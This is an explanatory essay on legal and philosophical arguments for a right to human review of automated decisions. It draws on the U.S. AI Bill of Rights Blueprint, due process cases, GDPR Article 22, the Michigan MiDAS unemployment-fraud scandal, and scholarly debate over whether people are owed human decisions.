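# The right to a human alternative and human fallback in automated decisions

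## What is a right to a human alternative, and where does the idea come from?

A right to a human alternative is a right to have a person, not only software, deal with a decision that matters to you. Governments and companies use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, an apartment or a welfare payment. A decision counts as automated when software makes it or substantially shapes it. People who argue about this right often use one phrase for several different arrangements, and an ordinary case is enough to show how they differ.

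Suppose a woman receives monthly food assistance from her state. At a periodic review, the agency's software compares her file with employers' wage records, finds earnings under her Social Security number that put her over the income limit, and ends her benefit. But the earnings are someone else's, recorded under her number because an employer mistyped a digit. Anyone who phoned that employer would find the mistake in ten minutes.

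She might ask for such a person at the start. The agency could let people tick a box to have a caseworker do the check instead of the software. That choice is an opt-out, and the caseworker's check is the human alternative. The opt-out helps only people who know that software will decide and who distrust it before anything has gone wrong, and this woman had no reason to distrust it.

The law might instead require a prior human decision, meaning that a caseworker decides every proposed refusal before it takes effect. The woman does not have to ask for this or even know that the agency uses software, so it protects people who would never complain. However, the agency must spend staff time on every refusal, including the correct ones.

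Alternatively, the agency sends the refusal and she appeals, asking it to reconsider. She gets human review if a person with authority to change the result considers her appeal, but the agency could instead run the same records through the same software again. Even a human review would come after the refusal, so she goes without the money while she waits unless the rules keep the payments going.

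Fallback deals with breakdowns. Say the agency's website cannot match her face to the photograph on her driver's license and will not let her log in to complete the check. Nobody has decided anything yet, so she has nothing to appeal. She needs a telephone number or an office where a person can take over and finish the job. (Some writers stretch "fallback" to cover errors and disputed decisions too, and there it runs into appeal.)

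A law can grant a right to opt out, a right to appeal, or a right to a prior human decision without granting the others, and the choice affects both cost and fairness. Opt-outs and appeals cost the agency more as more people request them, while the cost of prior human decisions rises with the number of refusals, whether or not anyone objects.

### The Blueprint of October 2022

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) gathered most of this under one heading. The white paper sets out five principles: automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, should protect people's data, should come with notice and explanation, and should let people opt out, where appropriate, and reach a person who can fix problems. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, the officials who announced it on October 4, wrote that they had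 heard from hundreds of people over a year. They said the Blueprint was for people including older Americans who lost health benefits because of a change to an algorithm.

The office's legal disclaimer describes the Blueprint as "non-binding", says it is not government policy, and rules out any right that a person could enforce in court, so the woman with the mistyped digit could not have used it against her state. According to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field*, senior officials told reporters that they expected enforcement to come sector by sector, with the housing department, for instance, investigating discrimination by algorithms in housing prices.

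The office acknowledged that parts of what it wanted would need new legislation, while the Constitution or existing statutes already required other parts. For people who depend on public benefits, the existing requirements are substantial and date back half a century.

### Goldberg v. Kelly: a hearing before the money stops

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In the late 1960s, twenty welfare recipients in New York City sued under that guarantee because officials had stopped or were about to stop their payments without a hearing.

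After the suits began, the city required caseworkers who doubted that someone still qualified to discuss it with the recipient first. If the doubts remained, the caseworker recommended termination to a supervisor. A supervisor who agreed sent the recipient a letter with the reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the record, and could add a written statement. If that official also agreed, payments stopped at once. The recipient could then request a "fair hearing" before an independent state officer, and anyone who won received the missing payments.

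In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough. The city had to offer the hearing before it cut the payments. It had to give recipients notice of its reasons and let them present their case orally to the official who would decide, question the witnesses against them, and bring a lawyer. The official had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the decision under review, and had to state the reasons and evidence for the result.

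Much of Justice Brennan's majority opinion is about timing. A family on welfare has nothing else to live on, so a wrongful cut deprives it of "the very means by which to live" while the dispute continues, and later repayment does not undo that. State rules required a fair hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more, but Brennan noted a concession at oral argument that those limits were not met in practice.

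The opinion gives three reasons why written submissions were not enough. Most recipients could not write well enough to make their case in a letter and could not get professional help. They also could not adapt a letter to the points the official seemed to think important. Finally, they could not safely rely on the caseworker to present their case, because the caseworker had usually collected the facts behind the proposed cut.

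Officials defended the old practice of ending benefits before holding a hearing by arguing that most people don't contest a termination, so the state saved on both hearings and benefit payments. The majority agreed that earlier hearings would cost more and that the state would probably never recover money paid to ineligible people in the meantime. But it thought that prompt scheduling and better use of staff could reduce the cost, and that the recipient's need outweighed the remainder. Justice Black, in dissent, objected that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe, sometimes to people who had deliberately defrauded it, and that the majority had substituted its own sense of fairness for the constitutional text.

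People handled every stage of the city's procedure, and the Court still found it defective, which is a good reason not to treat the mere presence of a person as the whole right. The recipients lacked a person who would hear them out, had not already decided against them, and could stop the cut in time. In the terms of the food-aid case, *Goldberg* combines an appeal with a decision by a person before the loss takes effect, though only for recipients who ask. It provides nothing like an opt-out. It also binds only government, so the Due Process Clause does not require a private lender or employer to give anyone a hearing.

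### Mathews v. Eldridge: three factors

Six years after *Goldberg*, the Court limited how far that decision's reasoning applied. A man named Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that it had tentatively found him no longer disabled. He replied that one point about his back was wrong and that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits ended that summer. He could have sought reconsideration and then a hearing before an administrative law judge, but he sued instead, claiming a right to a hearing before his benefits were cut off, like the one the New York recipients had won.

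He lost. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), set out three factors that courts should weigh when they ask how much procedure the Constitution requires:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the extra procedure would take.

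This works roughly like a cost-benefit test. Such a test multiplies the harm of a wrongful decision by how much the extra safeguard would lower the chance of one, then compares the result with the cost of the safeguard. The majority wrote no such formula and denied that money alone could settle the matter, but it accepted that at some point the cost of a further safeguard outweighs the benefit.

In Eldridge's case, each factor favored the government. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the majority presumed that a disabled worker who lost them would usually be less desperate than a family on welfare, even though the wait from cutoff to a decision after a hearing exceeded one year. It saw less risk of error because these cases usually turn on doctors' reports, which suit a written procedure better than disputes about who is telling the truth. It also expected hearings on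 demand to be expensive, since nearly everyone would ask for one if payments continued until the decision. Money spent on people who turned out not to qualify, the majority added, might leave less for those who did. Justice Brennan, now dissenting, called the presumption about hardship speculative. He pointed out that a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and that the family was sleeping in one bed because their furniture had been repossessed.

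The parties disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Among people who took an adverse reconsideration on to a hearing, 58.6% won. The government preferred a figure of 3.3%, which it calculated by dividing reversals by all denials, excluding reversals at the quicker reconsideration stage. Both figures can be accurate. People who go on to a hearing probably have better cases than those who give up, so the high figure overstates the general error rate. The low figure rests on the assumption that everyone who never appealed was correctly refused. The majority relied on neither, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage, so a reversal might reflect a new medical examination rather than an earlier mistake.

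The *Mathews* test can support either side in disputes over automated decisions. The woman who lost her food benefit has a strong claim on the first factor, and the second also favors her because a short call by a caseworker would have caught the error. But the majority wrote that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" should shape the rules, and it gave substantial weight to officials' good-faith view that their procedures were fair. An agency whose software is right nearly all the time can argue that a mistyped digit is one of those exceptions.

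### Article 22 and the meaning of "solely"

European law addresses automated decisions directly. In 1978, France restricted decisions based only on automated profiles of people. An EU directive adopted the idea in 1995, and it is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Unlike the American due process cases, Article 22 covers private companies as well as public bodies.

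Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of credit is the standard example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if national or EU law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organization relies on contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

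European regulators, and later the EU's Court of Justice, have read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, although its wording sounds like an opt-out. The default is therefore close to requiring that a human make the decision in the first place. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can instead request human review afterwards.

Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the word "solely". The European data protection authorities take it to mean that no person has any meaningful part in the decision. A clerk who routinely passes on the computer's answer does not count. The person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must look at the relevant information. This still leaves a large gap, because one genuine human step takes the decision outside Article 22 altogether. A company can split the work so that one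 firm's software produces the assessment and another firm's employee makes the decision.

The Court of Justice ruled on that arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had rejected a loan applicant after SCHUFA supplied an unfavorable score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could say that the lender had decided, the lender could say that its staff had, and nobody would both owe the applicant an explanation and be able to give one. The court did not say how much reliance counts as strong, and it left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

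Britain and the EU have since moved to loosen the article. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 limits the near-prohibition to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organizations can fully automate other decisions if they inform people and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which full automation is lawful. The campaign group EDRi (2026) described this as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council settled its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but the European Parliament still had none, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council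 agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The existing Article 22 stays in force until the two agree on a text.

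## What does the Blueprint's principle ask for?

The Blueprint avoids the European difficulty with the word "solely" because adding a human step does not take a decision outside its scope. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy meant the five principles to cover any software that makes a decision or helps a person make one, provided the software could meaningfully affect someone's rights, opportunities or access to critical services.

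The fifth principle, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", has two main parts. People should be able to opt out of an automated system in favor of a person, and they should have quick access to a person if the system fails, makes an error or produces a result they want to contest. The office used "fallback" for all of this second kind of access, including appeals.

### Opting out

The Blueprint says that organizations should tell people, briefly and clearly, that they may opt out and how to do it, and should check that people can find and understand the instructions. Neither the request nor the human process that follows should be unreasonably burdensome, and nobody who opts out should be "disadvantaged for that choice".

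This last condition is hard to meet. If a lender's software answers in a minute and its loan officer takes three weeks, an applicant who opts out may lose the house she wanted, even though the lender did not mean to penalize her. The office wanted the human process to be timely but did not say how much slower than the software it could be.

One of the office's examples comes from Colorado, where people applying for unemployment benefits had to verify their identity with a smartphone. The state had no readily available human alternative, so many people could not get benefits. An opt-out suits this kind of problem because people without a smartphone know at once that they cannot use the system. In some cases the law already requires an alternative, for example as a reasonable accommodation for a disability.

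### What a fallback should be like

The seven qualities the office listed include proportionality, which means more staff and closer oversight where the software has more power over people's lives. A fallback should also be accessible, meaning easy to find and use. Organizations should test it with people who had trouble with the automated system, since they are the most likely to need it. It should be convenient, so that reaching a person is not unreasonably harder than using the software. It should be equitable, both in its outcomes and in how well it serves disadvantaged communities. The organization should maintain it for as long as the software is in use.

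The sixth quality is timeliness, and how quickly help must come depends on the system. The office wanted immediate help, or where possible help before the harm occurs, for voting, access to buildings, critical parts of health care, and any system that can withhold wages or impose immediate financial penalties. In voting, for example, many places use software to compare the signature on a mail-in ballot with the one on file. The software is less reliable for some voters, including people with disabilities and people who have changed their names. By 2022, at least 24 states required officials to let voters fix signature problems and have their ballots counted.

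Finally, a fallback should be effective, which means that a person's decision to overrule the software must take effect. Suppose a caseworker discovers the mistyped digit that ended the woman's food assistance in the earlier example, and corrects her file. The payment program may still list her as ineligible, and a separate collections program may still be sending her bills for past benefits. Under the Blueprint, the agency should enter the new decision in every part of the system and reverse the effects of the old one, in this case by paying the missed benefits and cancelling the debt. It should also take steps to prevent a repeat, or the same wage record will end her benefits again at the next review.

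The person also needs to feel able to overrule the software. In another of the office's examples, a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and she could not get pain medication. She found the cause, but her doctors were afraid to override the software.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

The office also described a state system that wrongly flagged unemployment claims as fraudulent. The office said people lost wages and tax refunds without any chance to explain themselves or have a person review the case. It didn't name the state, but the system was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to court records, what happened was more complicated than the office's description.

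Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 recession, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). State auditors had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* reports that a contractor recommended automation partly to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh. It also gives the fullest description of how the system worked from October 2013.

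MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the software divided the total equally among the thirteen weeks. If a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other eight, the software would credit him with $500 in every week, so he would seem to have been working while he claimed. One plaintiff's file showed wages of exactly $733.45 a week for nearly three months.

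Michigan law treats an overpayment as fraud only if the claimant caused it by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. MiDAS could not judge intent. It generated a questionnaire that asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and gave a list of possible reasons why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Anyone who chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or reported for them, got a finding of intentional fraud, even if they had denied intentionally giving false information. So did anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

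Many people never saw the questionnaire. The software went back six years, so it often wrote to people who had long since stopped collecting benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. The emails told them to check their accounts but didn't mention fraud, and the system kept sending letters to addresses even after earlier mail had come back. But the court noted that some plaintiffs had ignored messages. Someone had opened one woman's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding against her.

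The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, with interest at 1% a month. It billed that woman, Patti Jo Cahoo, $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. People had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system automatically demanded payment and then took tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages.

Staff could carry out every stage except generating the questionnaire, and the plaintiffs eventually dropped their claim that human review hardly ever happened. But staff who decided cases used the same if-then rules as the software. The same court observed in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) that the rule that silence meant fraud was the agency's own and predated its work with the software vendor. Automation let the agency apply a bad rule to tens of thousands of cases and collect the money with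 little further effort.

The agency stopped using software to decide fraud cases in August 2015. That November the U.S. Department of Labor reported that Michigan had broken federal law by, among other things, finding willful misrepresentation without having staff assess it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a 2017 settlement of a federal suit that committed the agency to the practices it had adopted since 2015. Trained staff would review every potential fraud case, and the agency would send notices by post as well as email and hold off on collection while an appeal was pending.

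Staff also rechecked the old cases. People often give the error rate as 93%, a figure that the Associated Press (2017) reported for cases the software had decided. It comes from an early batch. The final results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers all the cases in which nobody had appealed:

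| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

Another 4,955 cases had gone through appeals, for a total of 67,739 cases involving 49,910 people. The district court's figure of 67,740 "individuals" is probably a count of these cases. The agency's figures on the role of software are hard to reconcile. The table attributes 64% of the unappealed cases to the computer program, but the district court reported an agency estimate that about 14.8% of findings came from what an earlier group of plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication".

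The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have, but had not intended fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply, whatever the person had done. The percentages therefore measure how often the agency lacked grounds for calling someone a fraud, which is still a serious failure when the penalty can be four times the debt.

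The lower reversal rate among cases that went to an investigator may be partly due to human judgment, or the agency may have sent investigators the stronger cases. Either way, a 44% reversal rate is very high for a process that included a person. Midway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to the averaging of quarterly wages, which produced misleading numbers that the staff had also relied on.

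Appeals caught few of these mistakes. People appealed only about 7% of the cases, and review overturned most of the findings they did not appeal. The government's method in *Mathews* counted every unappealed refusal as correct. It would have given Michigan an error rate of no more than 7%, even if every appeal had succeeded.

An appeal did not necessarily stop the collection, either. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, and the agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, with the protest still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. It declared its findings void in September and later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Bauserman's fallback was eventually effective, at least for the refund,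 but it was not timely.

In that 2022 decision, the court allowed him and others to seek damages for the alleged violation of due process. The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The settlement was separate from the $20.8 million the agency had said in 2017 it was refunding. The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) describes an earlier ruling that had limited the case to people whose money the state first took on or after March 9, 2015. That left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Awards for economic loss averaged $1,923, before a supplement of $1,139 each. Another 969 awards, averaging $4,131, went to people who had suffered hardships such as bankruptcy or eviction.

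Cahoo and three others did less well in federal court. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published on FindLaw, an appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity in 2023. *Goldberg* concerned benefits that people were still receiving, whereas these four had already stopped collecting when the agency accused them. The agency had sent them notices and given them 30 days to object, months or years before it took any money. The judges held that no earlier case had clearly established that the notices were inadequate, but did not decide whether they were. Michigan therefore formally offered a hearing before the harm, but it fell short on what the Blueprint calls accessibility, since many people did not know that they had anything to appeal.

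### Training, sensitive domains and reporting

The White House's Blueprint concedes that a human alternative or fallback "will not always have the right answer", but defends it as a check on automated systems. Everyone who operates a system or interprets its output should therefore be trained regularly, including in how to resist automation bias, which researchers have measured in experiments. Organizations should also assess whether human involvement makes a tested system less safe or more discriminatory, and change that involvement if it does. Such training might have led Michigan's staff to question the averaged wages, but it would not have given them permission to depart from the agency's rules.

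Stricter expectations apply in "sensitive domains", including criminal justice, employment, education and health. In these domains, organizations should limit a system to a defined goal, justify each piece of data it uses, and test it in the setting where they will use it. They should also consider waiving trade secrecy where oversight requires it, including by disclosing source code in a lawsuit. SCHUFA's refusal to explain its credit scores would be hard to reconcile with that expectation.

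Most importantly, a person should consider the case before a high-risk decision. Software may give people information or good outcomes directly, but it should not intervene by itself in matters such as sentencing or medical care. This comes close to requiring a prior human decision, although "consideration" is a looser word. The Blueprint is inconsistent about how far the rule extends. Its one-paragraph statement of the principle covers "adverse or high-risk decisions", while the detailed guidance covers only high-risk ones. An ordinary job rejection is adverse, but it may not be high-risk. The office's own employment example, for which it cited a Bloomberg article about Amazon, is a large company whose automated system fired workers with no human review or appeal. The named domains do not include government benefits, but the list is open-ended, and the office's definition, which depends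 on whether an activity can cause material harm, would easily cover Michigan's fraud cases.

The office also wanted organizations to publish regular figures on who chooses the human alternative, how many people ask for human consideration, how often they have to ask again, and the average and longest waits. Where trade secrets, law enforcement or national security prevent publication, it wanted the figures to go to oversight bodies instead. Such reports could show that a telephone line goes unanswered. But counts of requests and waiting times would not reveal errors in decisions that nobody contests, and in Michigan those were the great majority.

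### "Where appropriate"

The qualifier "where appropriate" applies to the opt-out, not to the fallback. The office said appropriateness should depend on "reasonable expectations in a given context", with a focus on accessibility and on protecting people from especially harmful effects. It did not say who should decide what is appropriate. Because the Blueprint is not binding, the deployer decides in practice, unless another law or rule applies, such as the rules the White House budget office later issued for federal agencies.

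Reasonable expectations are a weak basis for a right. The office pointed to services that already had a human route, such as paper and telephone applications for benefits, call centers where a customer can dial zero for an operator, and airport staff who supervise automated identity checks. People expect a person there because there has usually been one. If companies and agencies remove the staff, that expectation may fade, which would weaken the case for an opt-out just as people lose the alternative. The references to accessibility and serious harm limit this problem because they give a reason to keep a human route whatever people have come to expect.

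The exceptions are broader and also cover the fallback. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accepted that some or all of the principles might not suit systems that serve a government agency's mission, and that police might need to withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. National security and defense activities could follow their own safeguards. Exceptions might also be necessary to fit "the practicalities of a specific use case" or to balance competing public interests, and "other regulatory contexts" besides law enforcement might require different ways of protecting people's rights. An agency that investigates benefit fraud could plausibly invoke several of these exceptions.

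## Why should anyone be owed a human decision?

The Blueprint defends human alternatives and fallbacks mainly as a check on systems that go wrong. If software came to make fewer mistakes than the people checking it, this reason would no longer apply, and a deployer could plausibly say that a human alternative was no longer appropriate. Legal scholars and others have offered other reasons, some of which would still apply. The reasons also support different protections, so someone can believe that every refused applicant deserves an appeal without believing that people should be able to opt out of automated decisions.

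### Facts the software has no field for

Predictive software usually works from a fixed set of inputs. A person can consider information that nobody planned for, such as when a judge who has read a defendant's file learns in the courtroom that he has children to support. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) base their case for a new right partly on this difference.

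Their main worry is that developers train and test models on overall performance, and a model that is 95% accurate across a population may still be wrong about a particular applicant. Nobody can list the exceptions in advance, because a developer who could would correct the model. Human lenders and employers have blind spots too, but these differ from person to person. When many employers screen applicants with the same software, they can all reject the same person.

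The proposed right forbids decision-makers from presuming that a model suits the person they are judging. The more harm a decision could do, the surer they must be. They must also consider how much the model takes into account about the person and how uncertain its prediction remains. More data can reduce that uncertainty but not eliminate it, since later events may change the outcome. Cen and Raghavan imagine a rule that confines newborns for life if a model predicts that they will commit murder. Even a model that used every fact available at birth would not justify that harm.

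A decision can violate this right even if it is correct, as would happen if a system sentenced people by coin toss and the coin happened to be right. A careful system could respect the right and still make mistakes. Someone who invoked the right would first have to show that the decision-maker had neglected one of the factors. The decision-maker could answer that doing better would take too many resources or hurt other people disproportionately, and the claimant could then propose a workable alternative.

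The aim is to shift the burden of proof. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had consulted a risk score whose method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court ruled that he could have denied or explained the information that went into the score. Cen and Raghavan object that he would also have needed to check the data used to build the model.

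None of this strictly requires a person. Cen and Raghavan accept that the final decision-maker may be an algorithm, provided it takes proper account of uncertainty. Their premise about fixed inputs has also weakened. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have generative AI read hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment appeals and recommend a ruling. If the woman who lost her food assistance over a mistyped digit wrote a letter saying "those wages are not mine", a similar tool could read it, even though no designer had provided a field for that explanation. The argument therefore depends on software being worse than people at noticing such things, which will be true of some systems and not others.

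This argument supports an appeal better than it supports the other protections. An opt-out comes too early, because the affected person is often the only one who knows the missing fact and has no reason to mention it until something goes wrong. A caseworker who had to approve every refusal would see the same wage record as the software, unless the caseworker also contacted the woman or the employer.

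### Huq's case against the right

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has made the most systematic case that nobody is owed a human decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) focuses on decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those about welfare and bail. It leaves out causal and ethical questions, which he thought machine learning was unsuited to answer.

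He first considers what the right could mean. People choose a system's goal, its training data and the features it uses, so every automated decision already involves people, and a right to only that much involvement would add nothing. The right must mean that a person exercises judgment after the software has classified someone, and its defenders have to explain why human involvement at that point matters.

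He argues that they cannot do so by pointing to the opacity of software. Nobody can look inside an official's head either, and officials often can't explain their own conclusions. Engineers can at least build systems that keep tamper-evident records, or test a system by changing one input and seeing whether the result changes.

Accuracy does not support a right to a human decision either. American law does not guarantee anyone a correct result. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which means accepting that they will convict some innocent people. A person can demand only a process with an acceptable error rate, and Huq thinks software will often have a lower error rate than humans on tasks that either could do.

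He then considers an apparent counterexample from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one caught the error until one conscientious person looked into it, so it seems that Taylor was owed that human review.

Huq answers that reviewers also make mistakes, and that people whom the software correctly refused will appeal too. Wealth, education and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and a reviewer cannot easily tell who was wrongly refused.

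Human review could increase the total number of errors, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose software refuses benefits to 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Of those 50, 20 appeal, and so do 100 of the 950 who were correctly refused. The reviewer grants 16 of the valid appeals but also 20 of the invalid ones. Wrongful refusals fall from 50 to 34, but 20 people now get benefits they don't qualify for, so total errors rise from 50 to 54.

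For evidence, Huq cites studies in which officials who overrode risk scores made predictions less accurate. He also cites federal sentencing, where judges once had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. The sentencing example is weaker evidence than the studies because variation is not the same as error, and Huq concedes that disparities alone do not prove a system flawed.

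He also answers that many legal rules depend only on a closed list of facts, so nothing new a claimant said would matter. If the software does lack a relevant fact, he argues that the agency should improve the software for everyone, because correcting cases one at a time takes resources from testing and may keep a bad system going.

Huq tentatively suggests an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet the industry's common standards of performance. He leaves open what else due process, privacy and equality would require. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, endorses the argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* and expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions where those are better.

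### Where the argument is open to challenge

Huq's reply about Catherine Taylor looks much less decisive if one kind of error does more harm than the other. In the invented example, review prevents 16 wrongful refusals but causes 20 wrongful payments. Leaving aside the cost of staff, review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than one and a quarter times the harm of a wrongful payment. The majority in *Goldberg* would surely have thought it does for a family with nothing else to live on. Huq is right that wrongful payments have victims too, as the majority in *Mathews* had pointed out. But whether review is worthwhile depends on the program and on how good its reviewers are, so Huq's reply can't rule out human review in general.

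The point about closed rules doesn't address the most ordinary complaint, which is that a fact is wrong. The woman with the mistyped digit accepts the income limit and that wages count toward it, but she says one of the entries is false. An agency could reduce such errors by checking names as well as numbers, as Huq would prefer, but it has to find out about them first. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that people should be able to contest government decisions because one challenge can uncover an error that affects many cases.

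Michigan's record partly supports each side. Few people appealed the fraud findings, so only a review of the whole caseload showed how bad the system was. But staff did that review by rechecking individual cases, the kind of work Huq considers a poor use of resources.

His comparison with criminal trials also supports his argument less than it seems to. Criminal courts accept a risk of error only after the defendant has had an individual hearing and a chance to answer the evidence. Their practice gives us a reason to tolerate the mistakes that remain after a fair procedure, but little reason to think someone can be denied the procedure.

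Huq concedes a point that matters more than he acknowledges. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is. Both may be right, but only the friend's belief would have changed if the screen had been another color. Huq accepts that this difference matters when a government assigns responsibility for a past event, because penalties deter people only if they depend on what those people did. He sets the point aside because deterrence is the state's concern and because governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions.

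Michigan's software, however, accused people of past fraud. It averaged wages over the quarter, so its evidence could not distinguish an honest claimant from a dishonest one, and the honest one had every reason to object on his own behalf. Still, using actual weekly wages would have fixed this defect without any human decision, and the defect remained when staff used the averaged figures.

The right to a well-calibrated decision also has a practical weakness. An applicant who is wrongly refused usually knows that the decision was a mistake, but she rarely knows anything about the training data and would need an audit or a lawsuit to find out. Even if the system were found to be well calibrated, she would still have no benefits, because a well-calibrated system makes some mistakes and Huq does not regard a mistake by itself as a wrong.

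### Dignity and being heard

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the argument that machines should make decisions because people are flawed. They argue that it oversimplifies both human and machine decisions, and that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Comparing the error rates of people and machines leaves out what is usually called dignity.

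Dignity is hard to define, and Huq cites a survey that found five different meanings of the word in Supreme Court opinions. Cen and Raghavan try to clarify it by separating inherent dignity, which everyone has whether or not others acknowledge it, from dignity as recognition, which requires society to respect what is particular about each person. Dignity as recognition means that a decision that could do serious harm should follow real deliberation about the person's circumstances, even if the answer is still no. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1976 when it rejected mandatory death sentences because they left no room to consider the individual offender.

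Huq doubts that a human decider gives people this respect. In a crowded welfare office, a stranger may go through your failings in a few minutes, in public, and may dislike you, while software does none of these things. He suspects that the wish for a human decision is little more than an "aesthetic preference", which our children may not share. Coglianese adds that many people already prefer automated services. He says that customers who use eBay's automated dispute tool are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute, although this may only mean that frequent traders have more disputes.

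These are good objections to making everyone see a caseworker, but they support letting people choose. Some claimants will feel humiliated by an official and others by a machine, and an opt-out lets each avoid the treatment they find worse. Dignity is a much weaker reason for a prior human decision if the caseworker decides from the file, because nobody listens to the claimant. It is a stronger reason for an appeal at which she can speak, or for a hearing before the loss if waiting for an appeal would do serious harm.

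Whether this argument would still hold if machines improved depends on what recognition means. Capable software could provide recognition if that only means the decision reflects a person's particular circumstances. But if recognition requires another person to understand and respect her, software could not provide it, however accurate it became.

### A judge who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbor, for example, could one day be the defendant. In their view, this possibility of changing places makes a verdict part of how citizens govern themselves, and a machine that could never stand trial cannot provide that, however well it decides.

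In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez describe this as a deontic reason, meaning that it rests on duty rather than results. It would hold even if machines proved better by every practical measure. They also argue that judges who could be in the defendant's position are better able to show mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

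Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable for the ends it serves. Being subject to the law restrains human judges, who might well become careless or cruel if they were exempt. An AI judge might meet those ends in some other way, which would make role-reversibility unnecessary. The disagreement is over whether role-reversibility is only a safeguard or part of what makes a judgment legitimate. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez need the second claim, which is harder to prove and which evidence about performance cannot refute.

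A defendant may have a right to a judge who is capable of mercy without having a right to mercy itself. Huq's remark that nobody has a right to mercy, because it is discretionary by definition, is therefore only a partial answer.

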